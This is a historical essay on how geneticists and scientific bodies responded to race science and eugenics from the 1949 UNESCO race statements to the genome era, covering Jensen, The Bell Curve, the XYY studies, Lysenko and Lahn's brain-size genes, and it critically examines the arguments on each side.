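UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, decided in 1949 to fight racism by publicising scientific facts. That December it brought eight experts to Paris for three days to define race. Most were sociologists and anthropologists, and none was a geneticist, partly because the organiser had died and other invited scientists had withdrawn. One of the sociologists, Morris Ginsberg, wanted to separate the moral claim that people are equal from any factual claim. Ashley Montagu, a British-American anthropologist who had attacked the idea of race in a wartime book, believed science supported the moral claim, and he wrote the draft.

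UNESCO published the experts' statement on race on 18 July 1950. It considered the statement the most authoritative ever issued on the subject, according to JTA's *United Nations Scientific Study Repudiates Racial Theory; Condemns Racial Discrimination* (1950). The experts wrote that for practical social purposes race is "not so much a biological phenomenon as a social myth". They held that all ethnic groups achieve about the same on average when they have similar opportunities, and that personality and character have nothing to do with race. They added that biology supports an ethic of universal brotherhood, because people are born with a drive to cooperate.

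Reviewers had warned Montagu about these claims before publication. Maio and Santos, in *Antiracism and the uses of science in the post-World War II*, found the correspondence in UNESCO's archives. Dunn, the Columbia geneticist who had inspected the Eugenics Record Office, thought it was inaccurate to claim there was no evidence of inborn differences between groups. Otto Klineberg, a psychologist whose own research had undermined claims of Black inferiority, asked for a less dogmatic text. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky feared that overstatements would expose the whole document "to attack by racialists". Montagu made only superficial changes and insisted that universal brotherhood was a scientific fact. Julian Huxley wrote that he would not like his name to appear on the document, but it appeared in a list of scientists whose criticisms Montagu had received.

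Critics attacked the statement within months in the British anthropological journal *Man*. Some were plainly prejudiced. The primatologist Osman Hill, for example, cited the "well known musical attributes of the Negroids" as evidence of mental differences. Others shared the statement's aims but objected, as the reviewers had, that nobody had proved there were no mental differences. Some people took these objections as a victory for racism. UNESCO therefore called a second meeting in June 1951, this time of twelve physical anthropologists and geneticists, and preferred to invite people who had criticised the first text.

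| Subject | 1950 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| What race is | For social purposes, mostly a myth | A way of classifying groups by mainly inherited physical differences |
| Mental ability | The range is much the same in all groups | No basis for believing that groups differ, though some differences are possible |
| Universal brotherhood | Supported by biology | Left out |
| Mixed marriages | No evidence of biological harm | No evidence of biological harm |
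| Equal rights | Do not depend on equal endowment | Do not depend on equal endowment |

ASHG credits the scientists who wrote the 1951 UNESCO statement with concluding that race was a social construct, but that conclusion is much closer to the 1950 statement, which they had rewritten.

UNESCO then sent the new draft to a long list of specialists and printed their replies in *The Race Concept* (1952). Twenty-three approved it without reservation, among them William Castle, who had written the Harvard textbook on genetics and eugenics. Another 29 agreed with its general sense but had criticisms, some serious. Four, including Fisher, opposed it outright, as did most of the German scientists consulted.

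Muller gave the most careful objection. He argued that genes affecting the mind follow the same laws as other genes, and that races differ in the frequency of genes for physical traits, so it would be strange if they did not also differ in some genes for mental traits. He thought most geneticists would agree, but that nobody could tell how large such differences were because upbringing had such large effects. A people thought deficient in a trait might even have the stronger genetic basis for it. Schraiber and Edge's formula later expressed this possibility mathematically, showing how a worse environment can hide a genetic advantage. Muller wanted to base the case for equal treatment on the large overlap between groups and on everyone's capacity to take part in modern life.

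Laurence Snyder, another American geneticist, replied that having no reason to believe two groups differ is not the same as having a reason to believe they are identical. His logic was right, but Muller was worried about what readers would infer. Fisher started from the same premise as Muller but went much further, concluding that groups differ profoundly in inborn capacity. That conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, because the effects of differences at many genes can largely cancel out.

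Even the second committee went beyond its evidence in one place, when it claimed "good evidence" that races given similar opportunities hardly differ in average test performance. The biologist Ernst Mayr, who applauded the statement as a whole, knew of no experiment in which random groups from two races had grown up in similar environments. He suggested writing instead that no one had produced evidence of a difference.

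Both committees had stated that equal rights do not depend on equal endowment, and almost all their critics agreed. But the 1950 committee also asserted more about endowment than anyone knew. This shifted the argument to claims it could not defend well, and made a scientific correction look like a political defeat. The geneticist Curt Stern thought that scientists had enough prestige for "It is not proven" to be an effective reply, and that they risked wasting that prestige by opposing bad ideas with disputed opinions.

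Newspapers in more than 18 countries printed UNESCO's first statement on race, and the Assembly of the French Union voted to put it in school syllabuses, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on readers. In the nearest thing to a test, an informal one, a geneticist named Steinberg showed the 1951 draft to some physicians and other graduates without scientific training, and all of them found it very difficult to read. An anthropologist in southern Africa, who had hoped to use it in his work for better race relations, said he could not explain it to his neighbours, Black or white. UNESCO issued two further statements, in 1964 and 1967.

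### Changing the name

Penrose succeeded Fisher in 1945 as Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London, and disliked the title so much that he avoided the department's headed notepaper. In 1954 he changed the name of its journal from *Annals of Eugenics* to *Annals of Human Genetics*, explaining that almost all its recent papers were already about human genetics. Renaming the department took longer, because the university's administrators feared the legal consequences of altering Francis Galton's bequest. In 1961 Penrose was still complaining about the "stigma of eugenics", a phrase that *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006) takes as its starting point. The department became Human Genetics and Biometry in 1963.

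The American Eugenics Society changed its names for a different reason. Its long-time leader, Frederick Osborn, wrote in 1968 that eugenic goals were most likely to be reached under another name. The society's journal, *Eugenics Quarterly*, became *Social Biology* in 1969, and the society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology in 1972. Osborn had dropped the older movement's talk of superior races and classes and wanted parents to choose freely, but he still hoped that the people with the best qualities would choose to have the most children.

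Penrose had changed the research before he changed the journal's title. Osborn, by contrast, dropped the word "eugenics" because it had become a hindrance, and he kept a milder version of the eugenic aim.

### How different was the American Society of Human Genetics?

The scientists who planned ASHG met in Chicago in December 1947. According to Nelson's *From the President's Desk*, they wondered whether it was too soon to draw attention to human genetics again, but thought proper research was the best answer to its misuse. They founded the society in 1948 with Muller as president.

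Nine ASHG presidents also served at some point as directors or presidents of the American Eugenics Society. Three of them, Snyder, Clarence Oliver and Bentley Glass, held posts in both societies at once. Four of ASHG's first five presidents were among the nine (Nursing Clio, 2012). Eugenic money also helped start ASHG's journal. Osborn arranged part of the funding through the successor to a research association linked to the Eugenics Record Office, and the rest came from Draper's Pioneer Fund, as Resta and Paul recount.

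A seat on the American Eugenics Society's board does not show what someone believed. By the 1960s the society had shrunk from 1,260 members, mostly wealthy people without scientific training, to about 400 from science and medicine. Glass rejected claims of Black inferiority and supported desegregation. The presidents' proposals and actions are better evidence. Franz Kallmann, president in 1952, had trained in Germany under Rüdin and in 1935 had called for preventing healthy relatives of people with schizophrenia from having children. He then had to flee because of his Jewish ancestry but remained a eugenicist all his life. Nash Herndon, another president, advised North Carolina's sterilisation programme and carried out involuntary operations for it. In 1971 Glass wrote that avoiding parenthood "ought to be mandatory" where a child would be gravely disabled.

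But the usual justification had changed. In his 1949 presidential address, *Our Load of Mutations*, Muller argued that harmful mutations were accumulating because medicine now kept their carriers alive. He proposed that the most heavily burdened 3 per cent of people should volunteer not to have children. An example with invented numbers shows why so few might be enough to offset new mutations. Suppose one baby in five has a new harmful mutation, so the average person's total rises by 0.2 each generation. If the most burdened 3 per cent carry 6.5 more mutations than average, leaving them out lowers the average among the remaining parents by 0.03 × 6.5 / 0.97, which is also about 0.2. The scheme did not require ranking races or classes, but it still treated having children as a matter of the population's quality. It also required counting each person's harmful mutations, which nobody could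 do in 1949.

The American Society of Human Genetics found no position it had adopted that directly furthered eugenics, but it also found no sign that it had taken a strong stand to keep eugenicists out. It did not apologise for this history until 2023.

### Counselling without instructions

Medical genetics gave human geneticists work with a different purpose, helping families who had or feared an inherited disease. Sheldon Reed, one of the nine presidents, coined the term "genetic counseling" in 1947. Paul (2011), in *From Eugenics to Medical Genetics*, quotes his recollection that he meant "a kind of genetic social work without eugenic connotations". The term replaced older ones such as "genetic hygiene". Counsellors came to follow a rule of non-directiveness, explaining the risk and leaving the decision to the parents. Wertz and Fletcher, in *Counseling*, attribute this rule to the founders'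 wish to avoid accusations of coercion.

Many still expected the parents' decisions to benefit the population. Reed believed that people of normal intelligence who understood their genetic problems "will behave in the way that seems correct to society as a whole". In a 1961 article on counselling in *Eugenics Quarterly*, he and his co-author supposed that counselling might have some relationship to eugenics, but admitted that nobody knew what it was (Reed and Nordlie (1961), in *Genetic Counseling*). Until the 1980s, most researchers who studied counselling's effectiveness looked at how many disabled children were born or what parents decided about having children.

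Even so, non-directiveness changed more than the new names did. A couple who heard that their next child had a one in four chance of a disease could still have the child, whatever the counsellor hoped. People who came before North Carolina's sterilisation programme had no such choice. The rule protected parents from the counsellor's opinions without requiring him to give up those opinions, although he could still influence parents by how he described the risk.

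### Lysenko

Trofim Lysenko, whose doctrine the Soviet state forced on its geneticists, came from a peasant family and became famous in the late 1920s for vernalisation. This is the moistening and chilling of winter wheat seed so that it will produce a crop when sown in spring. The effect is real, but Lysenko exaggerated its benefits and claimed that such treatments could permanently change a plant's heredity. He denied that genes existed, and later claimed that wheat could turn into rye.

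Ordinary selection can look like the transformation Lysenko described. Suppose a farmer sows 1,000 grains of spring wheat in autumn, but ten of them are really winter wheat that got into the sack. Frost kills the other 990, so the next crop is entirely winter wheat, as if the cold had converted the seed. A careful experimenter would check for this by starting with pure seed and counting the plants that died, but Lysenko distrusted statistics and seldom ran proper controls.

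Soviet farm policy had caused a famine, and Lysenko offered the government quick improvements. His allies used the record of eugenics against their opponents, calling genetics a fascist science. Muller, who was working in Moscow, answered in 1936 that Lysenko's view had the uglier implication, because if living conditions altered heredity, generations of poverty would have made workers and colonised peoples genetically inferior. Muller left the country the next year. In 1938 the police shot Solomon Levit, who had directed Moscow's institute of medical genetics. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, was due to preside over the 1939 Edinburgh congress that produced the Geneticists' Manifesto, but the government did not let him go. He died in prison in 1943.

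In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. The announcement ended legal opposition to his views. Officials closed laboratories, withdrew textbooks and, by a common estimate, dismissed or demoted about 3,000 biologists.

Western geneticists mostly responded to Lysenko as individuals. Muller and the British physiologist Henry Dale resigned from the Soviet Academy of Sciences in protest. Haldane, a Communist, defended some of Lysenko's claims on BBC radio, where Fisher and others attacked them. Leaders of the Genetics Society of America disagreed about whether a scientific society should protest politically. They put much of their effort into public education, including a 1950 jubilee for fifty years of Mendelian genetics.

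There is little sign that any of this helped geneticists in the Soviet Union. Other Soviet scientists did more to help them. Physicists sheltered genetic research in their own institutes, and in 1955 about 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership against Lysenko. He lost the presidency of the academy the next year, but regained favour under Nikita Khrushchev and lost his power only after Khrushchev fell in 1964. The Carnegie Institution had closed the Eugenics Record Office by withdrawing its money, but Soviet geneticists had no independent funder to turn to, because the state that paid for their research also imposed Lysenko's doctrine.

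The Lysenko affair influenced the argument over race. Eugen Fischer, who had run the Berlin institute before Verschuer, told UNESCO that its 1951 statement resembled both Nazi doctrine and the Soviet decree in Lysenko's favour, because an official body was declaring which scientific conclusions were correct. UNESCO printed his complaint in its booklet, whereas a Soviet geneticist who made a similar complaint risked his job. Still, Fischer's warning about official doctrines had some merit, given how the 1950 statement was produced.

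### A journal for the dissenters

Scientists who rejected the new consensus on race organised around a new journal, *Mankind Quarterly*, which the Scottish anthropologist Robert Gayre founded in Edinburgh in 1960. His fellow editors were Henry Garrett, an American psychologist who had defended school segregation in court, and Reginald Ruggles Gates, a geneticist who thought that human races were separate species. Verschuer joined the advisory board, and Draper, whose fund had helped to start ASHG's journal, gave money to this one too.

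Two scientists who had supported UNESCO's statements were among the first to object to *Mankind Quarterly*. Juan Comas, one of the eight experts at the 1949 meeting, published a long criticism of it in *Current Anthropology* in 1961. The Yugoslav anthropologist Božo Škerlj, a survivor of the Dachau concentration camp, resigned from the journal's advisory board over its racism. But the editors had their own money and did not need other scientists' approval, and the journal was still publishing in the 2020s.

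## Race, intelligence and the first ethics budget, 1969 to 1999

*Mankind Quarterly* had few readers outside its own circle, but in early 1969 its main subject reached a mainstream journal. The *Harvard Educational Review* published a 123-page article by Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, called "How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?" His answer was "not much". Jensen (1978) later estimated that less than a tenth of the article was about race, but that part caused most of the uproar.

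His argument went roughly like this:

1. IQ tests measure a real ability, which predicts success at school better than anything else does.
2. Among white people, most of the variation in IQ is genetic. Jensen put its heritability at about 80 per cent.
3. Black Americans score about 15 points lower than white Americans on average, and extra schooling for poor children has not closed the gap.
4. The known differences in living conditions look too small to explain the gap.
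5. It is therefore a "not unreasonable hypothesis" that genes are strongly involved in it.

Jensen's argument fails when it moves from variation among white people to the gap between the two groups. Heritability within groups does not explain why groups differ, as Lewontin's two plots of maize show. Jensen's only other support was the claim that nobody had yet found a large enough environmental cause. He called Lewontin's objection a straw man. According to JanCoe's *Lewontin vs. Jensen debate*, Jensen granted that heritability could not prove a genetic difference between groups, but thought that high heritability made one more probable. That would follow only if the two groups' environments differed in the same ways, and by similar amounts, as the environments of people within one group.

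The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had already pointed out in *The Meaning of Dr. Jensen's Study of IQ Disparities*, in The Washington Post (1969), that the genes for skin colour could affect test scores through the alienation between the races, without any effect on the brain. No white child in the heritability studies had grown up Black. Lederberg admired much of Jensen's article, but he also pointed to a New York study in which poor women took vitamins and minerals during pregnancy. At age four, their children scored eight points higher than a comparison group. "With effects like that, why are we discussing anything else?" he asked. James Crow, a population geneticist whom the *Review* had asked for a reply, thought it foolish to deny that genetic differences were possible. But he wrote, in a passage that Time's *Intelligence* quotes, that nobody could predict their size or direction.

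Politicians took up the article quickly. In 1970 Jensen testified to Congress alongside opponents of school integration. Daniel Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, said that "the winds of Jensen were gusting through the capital at gale force" (quoted in Serpico, 2021, *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy*). Nixon later proposed ending programmes meant to equalise education, though he had other reasons to cut social spending.

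### The Genetics Society's resolution

ASHG set up a Social Issues Committee in 1967 and revived it in 1969 because of Jensen's article. The committee members disliked his methods but felt they "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". ASHG now acknowledges that they issued no statement and instead asked individual geneticists to write articles. They were also reluctant to speak about sickle-cell disease, even when states passed screening laws that did not distinguish healthy carriers from patients. One member, Robert Murray, protested to the society's president in 1972 that geneticists would share the blame if they kept quiet.

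The Genetics Society of America, whose roughly 2,600 members studied all kinds of organisms, was more ambitious. At its meeting in August 1973, activists from Berkeley presented a petition calling the work of Jensen, of the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Hans Eysenck, and of the physicist William Shockley "scientifically invalid". Members found the petition too strong and asked for a committee to write a statement on which the whole society could vote. Elizabeth Russell, a mouse geneticist, chaired the committee.

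The committee took more than a year and five drafts to write its statement. In one early draft, its members wrote that nobody should base policy on a racial difference in mental capacity "unless or until the reality of such a difference has been established". The wording implied that proof of a difference would justify unequal treatment, and they removed it. In January 1975 they sent GSA members the *Statement of GSA Members on Heredity, Race, and IQ*, by Echols, Nance and colleagues. It said, partly in capitals, that "there is NO CONVINCING EVIDENCE OF GENETIC DIFFERENCE IN INTELLIGENCE BETWEEN RACES."

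About 1,100 members replied, of whom some 88 per cent agreed with the scientific part and 96 per cent with the part on education. But about 85 people also wrote letters, and some of their criticisms were hard to answer. Earl Green, a colleague of Russell's, remarked that one could write the sentence in capitals "when there is no evidence of any sort at all". Norman Horowitz of the California Institute of Technology thought the statement morally weak. Racists argue that Black people are genetically inferior and so need not be treated equally. The committee had disputed the premise but not the inference, so its case for equality would fail if anyone ever found a difference. UNESCO's advisers had faced the same problem in 1950.

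The society's new president, Oliver Smithies, held back the approved text and wrote another. This angered many who had voted for the first. Lewontin complained that Smithies was overruling a large majority to satisfy a handful of critics. Justin Frost, a Berkeley geneticist, argued that if Shockley was telling the public that the evidence was convincing, the public should hear that most geneticists disagreed. A meeting in August 1975 settled on neither text, so Russell's committee wrote a third. This time 1,488 members replied, and 94 per cent supported it.

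| | January 1975 | Smithies's version, mid-1975 | January 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genetic difference in intelligence between races | No convincing evidence of one | Impossible at present to say | No convincing evidence either way |
| Warnings from history | Sterilisation, marriage and immigration laws | Early eugenics, Nazi Germany, Lysenko | Early eugenics, and denial that heredity matters |
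| Grounds for opposing discrimination | Mainly the lack of scientific support | Political values and respect for humanity | Respect for each individual |

Smithies (1976) told members that the society would release the result to the media. Instead the society printed it that summer in a supplement to its journal, among business matters such as the budget. Provine (1986), in *Geneticists and Race*, found only one published reference to it, a letter in *Science*. He blames poor publicity, and thinks that a plain admission of ignorance would have rebuked anyone who claimed to know that races differ. John Turner, a committee member, had predicted that "a politically sound statement will be a scientific weasel", and Serpico thinks the final text was too impartial to influence anyone. Serpico also thinks the society buried the resolution because its leaders had come to see how divided geneticists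 were.

Smithies was right about the logic, but his revision took a year and left the society without a simple message, although one was available. The Genetics Society of America explained in the final text that differences in environment alone can produce an average difference between racial groups, even when genes contribute to differences within them. That answers Jensen's main inference, and hardly any geneticist would have disputed it. The committee called the point particularly important, but weakened it by ending the same paragraph with the admission that there was no convincing evidence either way.

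### The National Front's leaflets

Within two years the National Front, a British neo-fascist party, was using Jensen's name to recruit schoolchildren. *Notes from England* (Rose and Rose, 1978) reproduces parts of the party's leaflet "How to Spot a Red Teacher". The leaflet told pupils that if a teacher said all races were equal, they should reply that "top scientists like Jensen and Eysenck say this is rubbish". The party's national organiser, Martin Webster, thought Jensen's article had done more than anything else to give racists confidence.

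In a 1978 letter to *Nature*, the biologist Steven Rose called on Jensen and Eysenck to dissociate themselves from the party, and both did. According to *Spread This Like Wildfire!* (Carlson 2022), Eysenck declared himself "absolutely opposed to any form of racism" and thought that no one familiar with their work could read it as support for racist policies. Jensen also accused his left-wing critics of promoting a dogma of their own. Because both men rejected the party's politics, the leaflet was a case of appropriation, but neither withdrew the claim about race and intelligence that had made them useful to the party.

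In 1980 one of the party's journals cited two other scientists, the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Richard Dawkins, to argue that people's genes prevent them from living in a racially mixed society. Rose wrote to *Nature* again. Maynard Smith replied that "there is nothing in modern evolutionary biology which leads to this conclusion". This was a better answer than Eysenck's because it rejected the inference itself. Dawkins was annoyed at the party, but also at Rose for suggesting that his theory suited the political right.

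Carlson calls these replies toothless. They appeared in *Nature*, which few of the children who received the leaflet would have read. Billig (1979) tried to reach a wider public with *Psychology, Racism & Fascism*, a pamphlet for the anti-fascist magazine *Searchlight*. By then the party was already losing votes. Its share fell to 2 or 3 per cent in the local elections of spring 1978, which Rose and Rose credit to anti-racist campaigners. The Conservatives' harder line on immigration probably took some of its voters too, but nothing suggests that the scientists' denials made a difference.

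### The extra Y chromosome

Geneticists had meanwhile created a stereotype of their own, that men with an extra Y chromosome are violent. Most men have one X and one Y, but about one in a thousand has a second Y. In 1965 Patricia Jacobs and her colleagues in Edinburgh examined 197 men in a Scottish secure hospital and found seven with an extra Y. They called their paper "Aggressive behaviour, mental sub-normality and the XYY male". As ASHG notes, the XYY patients were less violent than the others, and Jacobs admitted in 1982 that she should have chosen another title. In 1968 newspapers wrongly reported that the Chicago murderer Richard Speck had an extra Y.

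Jacobs had looked only at men in an institution, so she could not know how XYY men usually live. Suppose that 1 man in 2,000 enters such an institution (an invented figure). Out of a million men, 500 would become patients, and about 18 of those would be XYY if the Scottish proportion held. But about 1,000 of the million would be XYY, so about 98 per cent of XYY men would never enter one. They would still be far more likely to do so than other men, and that difference needed explaining.

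One way to study XYY men fairly was to identify them at birth. The psychiatrist Stanley Walzer and the geneticist Park Gerald, both at Harvard, began screening newborn boys at a Boston maternity hospital in 1968. They told the parents of XYY boys about the result and followed the children as they grew up. In 1974 two biologists from Science for the People, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT, began campaigning to stop the study. They objected that staff had asked women for consent during labour. They also feared that parents who had read about "criminal chromosomes" would treat their sons differently, which could cause the problems Walzer was looking for. Walzer replied that he could help families whose sons had trouble learning. In March 1975 Harvard's medical faculty voted by a large majority to let the study continue. But Walzer stopped screening a few months later because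 the dispute had exhausted him and his family. He continued to see the boys he had already identified.

Researchers in Maryland had behaved worse. They tested boys in juvenile detention and gave the results to the correctional agencies. They also tested blood left over from anaemia tests at a Johns Hopkins daycare centre without telling the parents. Most of the children at both kinds of site were Black. After the American Civil Liberties Union complained, the researchers paused for almost two months and wrote better consent forms, which still did not promise confidentiality. In his 1975 address, ASHG's president, John Hamerton, conceded that the evidence linking XYY to deviance was limited, but said little about the harm to the people studied.

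Researchers in Denmark studied the link between XYY and crime without labelling any children. In 1976 Herman Witkin and his colleagues reported on 4,139 tall men whom they had traced through draft records and whose convictions were already on file. Five of the twelve XYY men in the group had a conviction, compared with 9 per cent of XY men, but the offences were mostly minor and only one of the five had been violent. Low scores on the army's intelligence test explained part of the difference. In 2012 a larger Danish study, of 161 XYY men, found about 40 per cent more convictions than among other men, but no clear excess after adjusting for social circumstances such as education.

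The Boston campaigners protected later families from a frightening and misleading label. But they were trying to stop a type of study needed to correct the stereotype. Researchers in Edinburgh, Denver and elsewhere followed XYY boys from birth. They found that the boys tended to be tall and more often had trouble with speech and reading, but mostly led ordinary lives. Beckwith and King had strong objections to the consent procedure and to labelling. Witkin's team showed that a different study design could meet those objections, at least for the question about crime.

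### Genes and crime in the 1990s

In 1992 David Wasserman of the University of Maryland was planning a conference called "Genetic Factors in Crime". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had granted it $78,000 from the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project. Wasserman had invited both critics and supporters of the research, but his brochure suggested that genetics might help identify people predisposed to crime. The timing was also bad, because in February Frederick Goodwin, a senior federal psychiatrist, had compared violence in American inner cities to the behaviour of monkeys in the jungle. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin and Black community leaders linked the conference to federal plans for research on violence, and that summer the NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, froze the grant.

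The university appealed and won. The NIH then gave Wasserman a larger grant for a broader programme, and the conference took place in September 1995 at a rural centre in Maryland. Protesters interrupted it for a couple of hours. Freezing the grant had delayed a meeting between geneticists and their critics by three years, and it did not stop the research they were going to discuss. The protests did improve the programme, which gave more room to the history of eugenics.

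Three months before that conference, the Behavior Genetics Association had a crisis over the same subject. In June 1995 its president, Glayde Whitney, who was known for research on taste in mice, suggested in his address to the association that genes might explain part of the difference in crime rates between Black and white Americans. Some members walked out. The association's leaders stated that he had not spoken for it, and its journal, which usually printed the president's address, did not print this one. But they did not expel him. Pierre Roubertoux, the president-elect, resigned in protest, as did another geneticist, Wim Crusio.

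Whitney published the address in *Mankind Quarterly* instead, and in 1998 he wrote a foreword to the autobiography of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. The association had distanced itself from his views, but it had no procedure for dealing with an officer who used his position to promote them. Its leaders feared setting a precedent for punishing opinions, and the association lost the president-elect who had objected.

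### *The Bell Curve*

*The Bell Curve*, the most widely read hereditarian book of the period, had appeared the autumn before, in 1994. In it, Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray argued that intelligence largely determines success in American life. They thought it "highly likely" that both genes and environment contribute to racial differences in IQ. The journalist Charles Lane found that the book cited five articles from *Mankind Quarterly* and many researchers whom the Pioneer Fund had supported.

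Herrnstein and Murray turned Jensen's reply about probability into a calculation. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If heritability is 60 per cent, the environment accounts for the other 40 per cent of the variance, or 90. The standard deviation due to environment is the square root of 90, about 9.5 points. For environment alone to cause a gap of 15 points, the average Black environment would have to be about 1.6 of these standard deviations below the white average, and so worse than the environments of 94 per cent of white people. Herrnstein and Murray thought so large a difference implausible.

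*How Heritability Misleads about Race* (Block 1996) describes a case where the same method fails. Between 1952 and 1982 the average IQ of Dutch 18-year-olds rose by 21 points, far too quickly for genetic change. By Herrnstein and Murray's method, the average man's environment in 1952 must have been 21/9.5, or about 2.2, standard deviations below the 1982 average, which is worse than the environments of about 99 per cent of the later group. Herrnstein and Murray would have had to call that even less plausible, yet it happened. Whatever raised Dutch scores affected nearly everyone, so it added little to the differences among people of the same age, and heritability studies could not detect it. Discrimination might lower Black Americans' scores in the same way.

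Block also imagines a society that regularly beats red-haired children over the head. Red-haired identical twins would both have low IQ scores wherever they grew up, so researchers would find that IQ was heritable. The genes responsible would be those for hair colour, and ending the beatings would remove their effect.

The official replies were slower and less pointed. The American Anthropological Association issued its *Statement on "Race" and Intelligence* (1994) that December, at least its fifth resolution against racism since 1961. In the same month, 52 academics signed a defence of mainstream intelligence research in the *Wall Street Journal*. They supported several of the book's claims about IQ but called the cause of the racial gap unsettled. A task force of the American Psychological Association reported in 1995 that nobody knew the cause, and that the little direct evidence available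 did not support a genetic explanation.

The advisers to the Human Genome Project's ethics programme wrote a reply too. ASHG declined to endorse it, saying that the methods behind the book's claims were not well enough understood. The society's journal printed the reply in 1996, several months after it was released. The book had sold about 400,000 copies in its first few months.

### Three to five per cent for ethics

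In 1988 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, took charge of the NIH's part of the genome project and announced, apparently without consulting anyone, that some of the money would go to studying its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The resulting programme spent more on bioethics than any government had before. The NIH began by giving ELSI about 3 per cent of its genome budget and raised the share to 5 per cent, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other federal funder, set aside about 3 per cent.

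Most of the money went as grants to university researchers in law, philosophy, medicine and social science. They studied who should see genetic information, how insurers and employers might use it, and how doctors should introduce new tests. Some grants paid for trials of ways to offer carrier tests for cystic fibrosis, and others for teaching materials. The programme also had a working group of outside experts that could recommend policies, led at first by the psychologist Nancy Wexler.

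ELSI's clearest influence was on policy about genetic discrimination. In 1993, a task force of its working group recommended that health insurers should not use genetic information to decide whom to cover. Congress banned the practice, along with genetic discrimination by employers, in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. ASHG and patients' groups had campaigned for the law for more than a decade, so ELSI deserves only part of the credit, but its researchers had described the problem and possible remedies before most people had taken a genetic test.

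Critics complained that the programme could study the consequences of the science but had no power over it. A committee of the House of Representatives pointed out in 1992 that ELSI's research had no reliable route to policy. The grant-holders could not delay or change a genome study, and the institute that ran the science also funded them. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who later chaired the working group, recalled Watson saying that he had wanted a group that would talk endlessly and get nothing done. He may have been joking. Andrews resigned in 1996, complaining of too small a budget and interference with the group's independence. The NIH and the Department of Energy dissolved the group the following year but kept the grants.

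## Genome-wide studies and published explanations, 2000 to 2021

The leaders of the Human Genome Project announced a first draft of the genome in June 2000, and over the next ten years the cost of reading DNA fell faster than most people had expected. *Race and IQ in the postgenomic age* (Richardson 2011) argues that this changed who could make claims about race and intelligence. Until then the claims had come mostly from psychologists who studied test scores and twins, and molecular geneticists could treat them as outside their responsibility. Now geneticists at leading laboratories had the tools and the money to look for genes linked to intelligence.

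### Lahn's brain-size genes

In September 2005 Bruce Lahn, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, published two papers in *Science* about the genes ASPM and microcephalin. Children who inherit two broken copies of either gene have very small brains. Lahn's team looked at the working versions in 1,186 adults from 59 populations, according to Bower's *Genes tied to recent brain evolution*. One version of each gene was common in Europe and Asia and rare in sub-Saharan Africa. The team estimated that this version was about 6,000 years old for ASPM and 37,000 for microcephalin, according to Scientific American's *Young and Evolving Brain*. Lahn argued that natural selection had spread both versions, and pointed out that the ASPM date roughly matched the growth of cities and writing, and the microcephalin date the first art in Europe.

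The papers contained some evidence of selection, though critics replied that migration and population growth could have produced the same pattern. The papers contained no evidence that either version affects brain size or intelligence in healthy people. Both genes help cells divide throughout the body. A broken copy probably stunts the brain because the early brain grows by very rapid cell division, but that doesn't mean a different working copy builds a bigger brain.

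Conservative and racist writers were delighted. John Derbyshire wrote in *National Review* that equal success for all groups "may be unattainable", and the white supremacist magazine *American Renaissance* announced a step forward for "race realism". These writers were only partly appropriating the research, because Lahn himself had suggested the connection with civilisation and told a reporter that society would have to face "some very difficult facts". Two of his co-authors, Sarah Tishkoff and Richard Hudson, later said they had never approved the conclusions about culture.

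Francis Collins, who ran the American government's genome institute, sent the papers to leading geneticists and asked for criticism. David Altshuler of the Broad Institute, a large genetics centre in Massachusetts, called the link to intelligence "wild speculation". By 2009 six studies had tested whether the two variants were linked to brain size or intelligence, and none had found a link. One of the six came from Lahn's own laboratory, and another from J. Philippe Rushton, a hereditarian psychologist who believed that Africans have smaller brains and would have welcomed a positive result. A few later papers reported effects on brain size in particular subgroups, such as men but not women.

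Lahn had already left the subject. In June 2006 he said, "It's getting too controversial," and blamed intellectual "police" (Regalado 2006, *How do genes affect intelligence?*). But his career hardly suffered. He received tenure that year, and the editors of *Science* had included his findings among their breakthroughs of 2005. The editors later printed technical criticisms but never discussed whether the claims about civilisation should have passed review.

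The correction worked well within science. It took at most four years and convinced nearly everyone in the field, but it did not reach the people who had celebrated the papers. Scientific American's *A Field at a Crossroads* reports that the Buffalo gunman's 2022 manifesto still cited a 2005 study, almost certainly one of Lahn's, linking brain size to a variant common in Europeans.

### The letter about Nicholas Wade's book

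Nicholas Wade of *The New York Times*, one of the reporters who had covered Lahn's papers, published *A Troublesome Inheritance* in May 2014. He argued that natural selection had continued in each region of the world until recently, that it had shaped social behaviour as well as skin colour, and that this helps explain why some societies are rich and others poor. He warned readers that the second half was speculative. For the first half he relied on population geneticists, including Noah Rosenberg, and took the groups that Rosenberg's computer program had found in 2002 as support for dividing humanity into five races.

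That August more than 130 population geneticists answered Wade in a letter to the *New York Times Book Review*. Rosenberg and Graham Coop, who later wrote the paper on tea drinking, were among the organisers. "We reject Wade's implication that our findings substantiate his guesswork," they wrote. They made no claim about whether groups differ in any inborn ability, a question that had got both the UNESCO panel of 1950 and the Genetics Society of America in 1975 into trouble. They avoided that trouble by writing only about what their own research supported. The letter also came out quickly, in a place where many of the book's likely readers would see it.

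Wade replied that politics had driven the letter and that most of the signatories had probably not read his book. The signatories had made this reply easier by listing no specific errors. The book had already been on sale for three months when the letter appeared, and nobody measured whether the letter changed any reader's mind. But the letter made it much harder to present Wade's argument as the view of population geneticists, and in 2022 the bioethicists Cho and Lee still included it in a list of resources against the racist use of genetics.

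### Why the education studies needed a million people

Wade could only speculate about genes for behaviour, because by 2014 researchers had identified hardly any. For years they had picked one plausible gene at a time and tested it in a few hundred people. In 2012 Christopher Chabris and colleagues checked 12 variants that earlier papers had linked to intelligence, in three samples totalling nearly 10,000 people. Of their 32 tests, only one was even weakly positive, about what chance would produce.

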